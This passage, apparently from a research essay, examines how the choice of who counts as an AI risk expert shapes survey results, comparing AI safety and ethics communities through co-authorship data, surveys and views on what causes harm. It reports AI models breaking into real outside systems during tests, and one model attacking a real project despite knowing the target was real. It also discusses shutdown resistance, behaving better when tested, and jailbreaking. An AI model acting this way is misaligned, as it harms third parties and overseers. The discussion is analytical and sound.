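$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+X} \approx \frac{4.92}{5.92} \approx 83.1\%$$

This is exactly the overall figure that Roytburg and Miller report. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, the figures they give after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors. It works only if every link counts as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no third category. So Roytburg and Miller must have put each mixed author on one side or the other, presumably the side that author leaned towards, but they don't give the rule. Since mixed authors make up half the network,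 a more accurate version of the headline would be that about five in six collaborations join people who lean the same way.

Another problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two people who have written all their papers together will always get the same label. Even if each paper were labelled by coin toss, co-authors would have matching labels more often than strangers would. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity and makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A fairer test would shuffle the labels of the papers and then work out each author's label again. Some of the gap between 50 and 83.1 per cent would disappear, though the published results don't show how much.

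AI safety and AI ethics look less divided when the comparison is between papers rather than people. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily fell to 71.2 per cent, and fewer than half of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields and so connect many papers each.

To see how much depends on such people, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, or about 46 people, are on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels, the top 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Most of the concentration is therefore unrelated to the split between safety and ethics. People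 with a very large number of co-authors will lie between almost any two groups. The share of chains that pass through the top 1 per cent also drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same happens in the shuffled network.

The last measure is how many pairs of authors can reach each other in a given number of steps, where one step goes from a person to a co-author. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random. This is better evidence of separation, although the gap is modest. The full results also contain a surprise:

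| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| **5** | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| **7** | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The same is true at seven steps, although the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant. This looks more like one fairly dense network of safety researchers and a scattered set of ethics researchers than two equally close communities, which fits the suggestion that AI ethics is a looser collection of disciplines. Someone who compiles a list by starting with a few known experts and following their co-authors will therefore probably find safety researchers faster, and may never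 reach some of the people who study bias or labour.

### Whom the surveys asked

Most survey designers choose some venues and write to everybody who has published there, without classifying individual papers. The best-known example is the survey series by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 edition added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The *FAQ* also reports that AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people that year and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15 per cent. The list of venues did not include FAccT or AIES.

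The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports on a 2024 survey and describes the respondents as people who had published at "top AI venues". The *FAQ* describes the method as very similar across editions, so the hiring auditor probably would not have been invited unless she had also published at a general conference.

The most quoted result is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who saw one version of this question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Critics suspected that worried safety researchers had been more willing to take part and had pushed the figure up. AI Impacts replied that only 10.3 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about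 the social impacts of machines smarter than people, which gives a rough upper limit for the share who work on AI safety. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5 per cent.

This answers the critics well. But it also means that this survey, like the one the UCL centre reported on, describes a profession, so it follows neither the narrow boundary nor the wide one. It also doesn't give separate results for ethics researchers.

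Adding more venues doesn't necessarily change this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) checked whether moving from two venues to six had affected the results, and found that NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample. This supports comparing results between years. However, all six venues publish mainly technical AI research, so the check doesn't show whether FAccT authors would have answered the same way.

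Surveys about ethics itself have followed the same practice. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports on a 2019 survey of researchers' views on trust and governance in AI, subjects that AI ethics researchers study. Invitations went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Some ethics researchers publish at those conferences, but the survey didn't specifically recruit them.

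The Pew Research Center used a much wider sampling frame for its 2024 survey. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) explain in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the United States has no ready-made list of AI experts, so they compiled one from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. These included FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which deals with equity and access in algorithms, as well as NeurIPS, AAAI and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. They found 8,377 names, and 1,013 people completed the survey, a response rate of 12 per cent.

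This frame is broader than the wide boundary, since a speaker at a finance summit may not study risk at all. But including a conference doesn't guarantee that its authors have much influence on the results. In Roytburg and Miller's data, FAccT and AIES together published 1,473 papers, while NeurIPS and AAAI published 29,544. If Pew's list had similar proportions, the two ethics conferences would supply about 5 per cent of the names from these four events. Even if all of them answered yes to a question and everyone else answered no, they would raise the combined share of yes answers by only about five percentage points. The true proportion could well be different, because Pew used a single year of each conference and included only people living in the United States.

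McClain and colleagues break down their results by gender, age and type of employer, but not by conference or field, so readers can't check how ethics researchers answered. However, 55 per cent of the experts were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. If only a small share of them came from ethics conferences, then this concern must be common among people who don't specialise in bias, and being concerned about bias is weak evidence that someone works in AI ethics.

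Field reported safety researchers as a separate group, alongside academics and people in industry, but had no group for ethics. Participants needed either graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience with it, so a sociologist with neither who interviews data workers could not have taken part. An auditor with a computing degree could have qualified, but would have counted as an academic or an industry professional.

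*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to covering both fields by accepting anyone who described their own work as relevant to AI safety and ethics. But it divided its 93 respondents into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, so even this survey doesn't compare safety researchers' answers with those of ethics researchers.

### Venue, keyword or self-description

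Selecting experts by venue is the easiest rule to apply and check, because anyone can look up who published at a conference. It works well for specialist conferences. About 92 per cent of FAccT and AIES papers passed both of Roytburg and Miller's filters, compared with 7 per cent of NeurIPS papers. So a compiler who invites FAccT authors will get people who work on AI ethics, but most NeurIPS authors work on something else.

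A venue rule leaves out researchers who publish elsewhere. FAccT and AIES contributed 1,349 of the papers that passed the filters, but there were 2,959 pure ethics papers in total, so at least 1,610 of these, or more than half, appeared at other conferences. Researchers who measure gender bias in translation software, for example, may publish mainly at language conferences. The problem is worse for safety, since SaTML contributed just 112 papers.

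Keyword searches can find people wherever they publish, but they make the errors described above. A language model that reads every abstract could avoid some of these errors, and Gemini's high agreement with the human checkers is encouraging. The instructions to the model then become the working definition of each field. Roytburg and Miller instructed their model to treat AI safety as concerning the technical challenges of advanced AI systems and to count AI governance as part of ethics. Other compilers might disagree with both choices, so compilers need to publish their instructions along with the list.

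Both rules miss people who don't publish. This is one reason Bo and colleagues relied on self-description. They wanted to include independent researchers, people who work on governance, and anyone who felt excluded by a narrow definition of AI safety. Self-description also avoids putting ethics researchers under a label they reject. But an open invitation has no fixed list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and people with strong opinions may be the most likely to respond.

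Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent to a version of AI Impacts' extinction question before the event began. The median among AI researchers had been 5 per cent. Some of the difference may come from changes to the wording and answer format, and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The audience also weren't a sample of experts. But people who turn up to hear about existential risk are hardly typical, and the same could be true of experts who answer an open call on social media. Bo and colleagues reduced this danger by recruiting mainly from the attendees of one conference on safe and ethical AI, and by contacting only people with some research experience.

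It seems best to combine the rules. Whoever compiles the list can use venues and publications to find names, which gives a fixed list and a response rate, and then ask each person in the questionnaire whether they work on AI safety, AI ethics, both or neither. This adds only one question, and it identifies people who work in both fields far better than counting keywords does, because researchers know which field they work in.

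### How mixed authors change a percentage

The effect of all this on a survey result is easy to calculate. Suppose that a survey asks safety, ethics and mixed authors whether they agree with some statement. The combined percentage is a weighted average:

$$P = \frac{n_S\,p_S + n_M\,p_M + n_E\,p_E}{n_S + n_M + n_E}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p* is the percentage of that group who agree, and *S*, *M* and *E* stand for safety, mixed and ethics.

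The last row of Roytburg and Miller's classification has 1,233 safety authors, 2,328 mixed authors and 1,003 ethics authors. In a hypothetical survey, 70 per cent of the safety authors and 20 per cent of the ethics authors agree that loss of control over AI is the most urgent risk. The survey leaves out the mixed authors, who might answer like either group.

| Who is on the list | Agreement if mixed authors answer like safety authors | Agreement if mixed authors answer like ethics authors |
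|---|---|---|
| **Safety only** | 70% | 70% |
| **Safety and mixed** | 70% | 37% |
| **Safety and ethics** | 48% | 48% |
| **All three** | 59% | 34% |

With everyone on the list, the result could be 59 per cent or 34 per cent, depending entirely on the people in the middle. The safety and ethics authors' views are the same in both cases.

Admitting the pure ethics authors, which is what people usually argue about, changes agreement less than the mixed authors' opinions do. If the list already contains the safety and mixed authors, adding the ethics authors lowers agreement from 70 to 59 per cent in one case and from 37 to 34 per cent in the other. Those are drops of 11 and 3 percentage points, while the mixed authors' opinions make a difference of 25. Even a narrow list with no pure ethics authors can go wrong. Someone who counts the mixed authors as safety researchers could report 37 per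 cent agreement among "AI safety experts", while someone who leaves them out reports 70 per cent.

In this example, the mixed authors' opinions can change the survey result by their share of the list multiplied by the gap between the other two groups, which is 0.51 × 50, or about 25 points. If a less sensitive keyword rule left only a tenth of the authors in the mixed group, the difference would shrink to 5 points. The keyword rule therefore directly affects the survey result, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

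Response rates affect the weights too. Suppose the list contains only the pure safety and pure ethics authors, whose combined agreement is 48 per cent. If a fifth of the safety authors reply but only a tenth of the ethics authors do, measured agreement will be about 56 per cent. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably more likely than others to answer its survey, though its sample contains too few of them to have much effect.

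The same arithmetic applies to Pew's results. McClain and colleagues found that 63 per cent of male experts and 36 per cent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Because 74 per cent of the respondents were men and 21 per cent were women, the overall figure was 56 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent. Readers can make this adjustment because Pew published separate figures for men and women. A similar breakdown by conference would have let them adjust for the share of respondents from FAccT and AIES.

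## Comparing beliefs about what causes AI harm

A survey can measure how many people on a list are worried about AI, but two people can be equally worried for incompatible reasons. Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs concerns those reasons. Haas says experts form these beliefs by analysing the practices behind "a central set of problems". Members of an epistemic community therefore need to share both a set of problems and an explanation of them.

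This makes the criterion easy to misapply to AI. Safety and ethics researchers mostly study different harms, so their explanations can differ without contradicting each other. It is more revealing to ask what each group would change to prevent the same harm.

### Two chains from cause to harm

The typical safety account starts with a capable system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this account to two ideas in Bostrom's work. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so an intelligent machine need not have good aims. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. A machine built to make paperclips might therefore kill people, without malice, to stop them switching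 it off. In cases of misuse, a person uses the system's abilities to pursue a harmful goal.

Ethics researchers' accounts of AI harm typically start with an institution. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with MIDAS, an algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In another case, a tenant screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. In both cases, institutions acted on a system's output, and the people affected couldn't quickly get the error corrected. Neither system had to be highly capable or have its own goals to cause this harm.

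Such errors often follow existing inequalities. Raji and colleagues also mention a hospital algorithm whose misjudgements mostly affected Black and lower-income patients.

| | Typical safety account | Typical ethics account |
|---|---|---|
| **First cause** | Training gives a capable system a goal that nobody intended, or someone sets out to misuse it | An institution adopts a system that rests on unequal data or doesn't work |
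| **How harm follows** | The system pursues the goal by means that nobody approved | The institution acts on the output, and people with little power bear the errors |
| **Why nobody stops it** | People can't see what the system is doing, or can't switch it off | The people affected can't see the reasons or appeal |
| **Typical remedy** | Better training, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring | Checks before adoption, explanations, appeals, liability |

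Both accounts can explain biased hiring software. A safety researcher could say that the developers specified the goal badly. They wanted software that would find good employees, but trained it to find people who resembled past employees, most of whom were men. The hiring auditor could accept this and add that the employer bought the software without checking it, and that the women it rejected never learned why. The researcher and the auditor agree about the facts but would intervene at different points. Retraining the model would fix this product, while a legal duty to test hiring software might also catch bias in later products. The appeals process that would have helped Russell would not help with a model that copies itself to a server its developer doesn't control.

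### Do the systems work well enough to be dangerous?

Raji and colleagues think that much of the debate about AI risk, in both fields, rests on a false assumption, namely that the systems work. They started from a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

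- impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal;
- engineering failures, including bad design and missing safety features;
- failures after deployment, for example when conditions change or someone attacks the system;
- communication failures, where the seller overstates or misrepresents what the product can do.

They call fears that people will lose control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature". They argue that worrying about choosing the wrong objective presumes an industry that can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, and in 2022 they saw little sign of one.

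Raji and colleagues make the same objection to fairness research. Much of it studies how to balance accuracy against fairness, which assumes that the model was accurate to begin with. Audits of hiring tools often apply the four-fifths rule, under which the software should pass at least 40 per cent of women if it passes 50 per cent of men. Raji and colleagues say these audits rarely mention whether the software can predict who will do the job well. The hiring auditor's paired applications have the same limitation, because software that picked people at random would pass her test despite being worthless. So ethics researchers don't all agree on what causes harm either, since some blame unequal treatment and others blame products that never worked for anyone.

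Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases for failure, so the cases show how systems fail but not how often. Their argument about loss of control also has a gap, because safety researchers fear exactly the kind of system that doesn't do what its developers intended but is good at doing something else.

Safety researchers can now reply with evidence from much more capable models. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

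Evidence of misbehaviour also comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a different test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

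This is a good answer to the objection that concern about loss of control is premature, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary products work. A landlord's screening tool doesn't become more accurate because another company's model can do freelance work. Even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

The incidents also don't show that only the safety account is right. In the Anthropic cases, an ethics researcher could correctly blame the people who connected the models to the internet by mistake, and a safety researcher could correctly say that a well-behaved model would have stopped anyway. The institute's replay is harder to explain by human carelessness alone, because the model attacked just as often when it had the relevant information.

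### Shared topics in 3,555 research papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the broadest comparison of what the two fields study. It covers risks, remedies and how papers in each field treat the other, based on 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers retrieved by 9 July 2025.

The ethics set contains every paper in the FAccT (942) and AIES (833) proceedings since 2018. For the safety set, they started with the peer-reviewed papers from their earlier review, then added papers, including preprints, from 35 organisations and from individual researchers identified in an earlier survey. The organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Google Research, Meta and RAND. Since the earlier review had only 383 papers, most of the safety set must come from these additions.

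The safety papers were selected by their content, but any paper published at FAccT or AIES counted as ethics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 paper on current AI as a potential existential risk factor, for instance, counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES. This rule exaggerates the overlap between the fields, since a safety paper published at AIES looks like an ethics paper about a safety topic.

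Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of them then gave each paper up to three labels on the basis of its title and abstract. Nobody independently checked these labels. Some risks turned up almost entirely in one set:

| Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|
| Racial disparity and injustice | Catastrophic risks |
| No recourse against automated decisions | Tampering with an agent's reward signal |
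| Software that manages workers | AI systems that improve themselves |
| Collecting data without consent | Collusion between AI agents |
| Unequal effects on climate and environment | Models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reach an answer |

The most common labels don't match the typical causal accounts very well. In the safety list, the most common is "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 uses, compared with 145 for goal and reward misspecification, 120 for risks from instrumental goals, and 34 for resistance to being shut down. In the ethics list, the most common is bias in automated decisions, with 843 uses, compared with 161 for gaps in liability and accountability, 75 for the capture of regulation by companies, and 16 for the abuse of data workers. A typical safety paper is therefore more likely to be about an ordinary engineering problem than a machine that resists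 correction, and a typical ethics paper is more likely to be about bias than corporate power. Anyone who uses researchers' field to infer what they believe causes AI harm will often be wrong.

Both sets of papers discuss systems whose workings people can't see, weak benchmarks, poor governance and malicious use, among other things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that the fields could work together on particular problems, which is reasonable. But they don't claim that the fields agree about causes, and the details suggest that often they don't:

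- **Opacity:** Ethics papers look at missing or useless explanations of automated decisions. Safety papers more often try to understand, monitor and control what happens inside a model.
- **Weak benchmarks:** Ethics researchers worry about missing unfair outcomes, while safety researchers worry about missing poor performance, misuse or uncontrollable capabilities.
- **Poor governance:** For ethics researchers the main problem is that nobody is liable for harm. Safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their use.
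- **Malicious use:** Both fields now study jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards, so their interests are closest here. Safety researchers have done much more of this work.

Opacity is the clearest example of this difficulty. A rejected job applicant and a researcher who suspects a model of deception would both say that opacity causes harm, but they mean different processes. The applicant needs a reason she can challenge, and a sentence in plain English may be enough. The researcher can't rely on the model's own explanation. A remedy for one problem may therefore not help with the other.

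Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the text of the two sets had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. They warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain part of this. A better test of shared beliefs would record the cause each paper gives for each harm, then compare only papers about the same harm.

### Tools, agents and familiar terms

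Field surveyed 111 AI experts directly about their causal beliefs, using nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and recruited most of the safety researchers through one fellowship in Cambridge.

The answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

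Field found these clusters by looking at which answers correlated, so they are groups of opinions rather than people. Many respondents must have held opinions from more than one cluster. Field reports that 77 per cent of respondents (78 per cent in the abstract) thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

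The typical ethics account, in which AI is a tool that does serious harm because of who controls it, doesn't clearly fit either cluster. Two of the written answers come close to it. One respondent said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people were wrong to expect catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that build up slowly.

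The comparison with safety researchers is based on very few people. They made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people at most, and all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven answers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.29 for the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 2.93 among academics. A gap that large is probably real, but the exact averages are unreliable.

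Most of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, 58 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the correlation behind this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

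Field's own experiment gives the theory little support. Each participant read one of four passages, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that served as a control. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. One short passage is a weak treatment, so this result does not show that information makes no difference.

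Whether familiarity with these terms is a fair test of expertise depends on the risk and the term. Someone who forecasts loss of control should understand why a system might resist being switched off and know something about supervising work that people can't fully check. Coherent extrapolated volition, the least familiar term in the survey, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Knowing that phrase, by contrast, mostly shows that someone has read a particular group of writers.

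People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14 per cent therefore accepted a belief close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Requiring familiarity with safety terms for a list of "AI risk experts" would thus largely test whether people belong to the safety community. The hiring auditor might fail that test, and many safety researchers might fail a similar one on disparate impact and the four-fifths rule. It would be fairer to describe a case and ask people to explain how the harm could happen.

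### Harm that accumulates

Kasirzadeh has tried to connect the two causal accounts. The conventional view of existential risk, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

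Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. The same attack might have caused a healthier society severe disruption for only a short time, but in this scenario markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

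The two hypotheses differ in where harm starts, how it spreads and how quickly it develops. In the first, a single superintelligence can reach every part of society at once, whereas in the second, many ordinary systems each damage one part and the damage combines. If the second is possible, a researcher who studies misinformation or surveillance may also be studying existential risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that strictly separating ethical from existential risks is unsound.

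The idea has spread among people who write about catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites it as related work, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks from whole systems of AI into decisive and accumulative ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday conversations with AI, but describes its scenario as an illustration rather than evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "accumulative systemic risks" as a safety category, with 114 uses. None of this shows that ethics researchers have adopted the idea to describe their own work.

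Some ethics researchers have reason not to explain the harms they study through Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. If biased software rejects a woman for a job, she has been wronged even if society never collapses, and the hypothesis doesn't account for that wrong unless her case helps to weaken institutions. The hypothesis makes ethics research relevant to existential risk, but it doesn't give the two fields a common explanation of the harms that most ethics researchers study.

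The scenario also depends on the claim that society couldn't recover. Kasirzadeh answers doubts about that claim by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but most of the institutions it disrupted recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and proposes computer simulations to explore the hypothesis.

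Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in her scenario makes things worse. In it, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although in the past people have organised against technologies, changed their minds about them and sometimes reversed a trend. This objection seems strong, and ethics research could help answer it. Appeals, audits and lawsuits are ways for people to push back, so the accumulative hypothesis needs an account of when they work.

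### The most specific statement each boundary supports

One way to see how the choice of who counts as an AI risk expert affects the group's beliefs about what causes harm is to write down the most specific statement about those causes that everyone in the group could plausibly accept.

| Boundary | Causal statement | What it implies about remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Highly capable AI can cause severe harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended while people are unable to correct it, or by giving malicious people new abilities. The danger grows with capability. | Control what systems can do and want, and who can use them |
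| **Wide** | AI causes harm when people rely on systems that they can't adequately understand, check or correct. | Improve oversight, in some unspecified way |
| **Two communities** | Safety researchers accept the narrow statement. Ethics researchers hold that institutions cause harm when they use AI on people who can't contest the results, and that this harm falls mainly on those with least power. | A separate set of remedies for each |

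Even the narrow statement has to be fairly cautious, because Field's safety researchers gave an average of only 3.71 out of 5 to the bolder claim that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation. The academics' average was not far below, at 3.35. The safety researchers were much surer that people can't always switch off a misbehaving system.

Safety researchers expect the danger to grow as systems improve, whereas many of the harms that Raji and colleagues describe would shrink if the products worked better. A statement broad enough to cover both views therefore has to leave out whether more capable systems are more or less dangerous. It also doesn't identify who should act, since it applies equally to a developer that can't interpret its model and to a state that won't hear an appeal.

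The wide statement leaves out some cases that the narrow one covers, such as a terrorist who understands an AI system well and uses it to design a weapon. To cover that case, it would have to be broadened to the claim that AI causes harm when people build, use or oversee it badly. Almost anyone could agree with that, including most of the companies that both groups criticise.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would be a more specific choice, but no survey shows that both groups accept it. Someone compiling a list could find out whether a better shared statement exists by describing a few concrete harms in a questionnaire and asking everyone whether a more capable system would make each harm more or less likely, and which single change would do most to prevent it.

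## Comparing what counts as evidence

Two researchers can agree on the cause of a harm and still disagree on how to prove it. Haas's third criterion, shared tests of validity, concerns whether they agree on what counts as evidence.

Much of what safety researchers fear hasn't happened, so they have to rely on predictions and on tests of existing systems. Ethics researchers mostly study harm that has already occurred, but companies or public agencies usually control the systems and records they need as evidence.

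### Evidence about harm that hasn't happened

Forecasts of near-term events are easy to check. Once the outcome is known, anyone can calculate a forecaster's Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over hundreds of questions about the coming year they separate good forecasters from bad ones. Brier scores can't do this for forecasts of human extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 and someone who gave it 16 per cent scores 0.0256, a tiny difference on a single question. If it does happen, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. A forecast of extinction therefore shows what informed people believe, and their record on shorter-term questions is only an indirect guide to whether they are right.

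A threat scenario describes a route from the present to a catastrophe. It can show that the route makes sense and where someone might block it, but it is a poor guide to probability, because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a 26 per cent chance. There may also be other routes that nobody has thought of. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about AI risk, collected this kind of reasoning by asking people how an imagined world had prevented a catastrophe. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. Their answers are still opinions, but this instruction makes them less likely to all repeat the opinion of one influential person.

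Model evaluations are closer to ordinary experiments. If a model deceives its supervisor in a test, it is capable of deception, but a model that passes may still be capable of it. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that this makes alignment research harder than most AI research, which only has to show what a system can do. Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure.

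A simple calculation shows how hard that is. Suppose that a model goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is given by:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. A model that did a million similar tasks a day might then fail 1,000 times daily. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they don't if the model can detect tests and behaves better in them. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system.

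Forum posts are more a way of publishing evidence than a kind of evidence. They make an argument public within hours, and anyone can criticize it. But a post may draw no objections either because it is correct or because nobody qualified has read it.

### Evidence about harm that has happened

The hiring auditor's method is unusually good at showing cause and effect, because the applications in each pair differ only in the applicant's sex. Suppose she submits 1,000 pairs, and the software picks only the man in 120 of them and only the woman in 60. If sex made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur less than once in 100,000 audits. But her result applies to one product at one time, and the vendor may change it the following week. She also can't tell from her result what happened to real applicants, or whether a manager ever overruled the software.

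Fieldwork can answer the last question. A researcher who spends months in a recruitment office might learn that managers ignore the scores when they are busy, which no test of the software would reveal. But one office may not be typical, and the employers with the most to hide are the least likely to let a researcher in.

Interviews are useful for learning how a harm unfolds and what it is like for the people affected. For example, data workers can describe what labelling violent images did to their sleep. But thirty interviews can't establish how common the problem is, especially if the people who agreed to talk were the worst affected.

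Peer-reviewed case studies combine such material with documents and court records. A case like Michigan's false fraud accusations proves that a certain kind of harm can happen and shows which safeguards failed. Like the failures Raji and colleagues collected, such cases don't show how often things go wrong. Peer reviewers can criticise the reasoning but usually can't repeat the interviews.

None of these methods works directly on systems that don't exist yet. Fieldwork, for example, requires a workplace where the system is already in use.

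The match between methods and fields is only approximate. *Big Picture AI Safety* relied on interviews, and many ethics researchers do mathematics. But when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research papers, they found almost no safety papers that used methods involving affected people in the research. Safety papers accounted for most of the work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

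### AI safety as an epistemic culture

The most direct study of how safety researchers produce knowledge is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices build the AI safety community and keep it going. They first traced the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They then examined four sites, which Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, lists as follows:

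1. Online community-building, through web forums and career advice.
2. AI forecasting.
3. AI safety research.
4. Prize competitions.

The article opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. The same people have taught her which problems matter and where to look for answers. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that such practices have merged several overlapping communities into one epistemic community, whose members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

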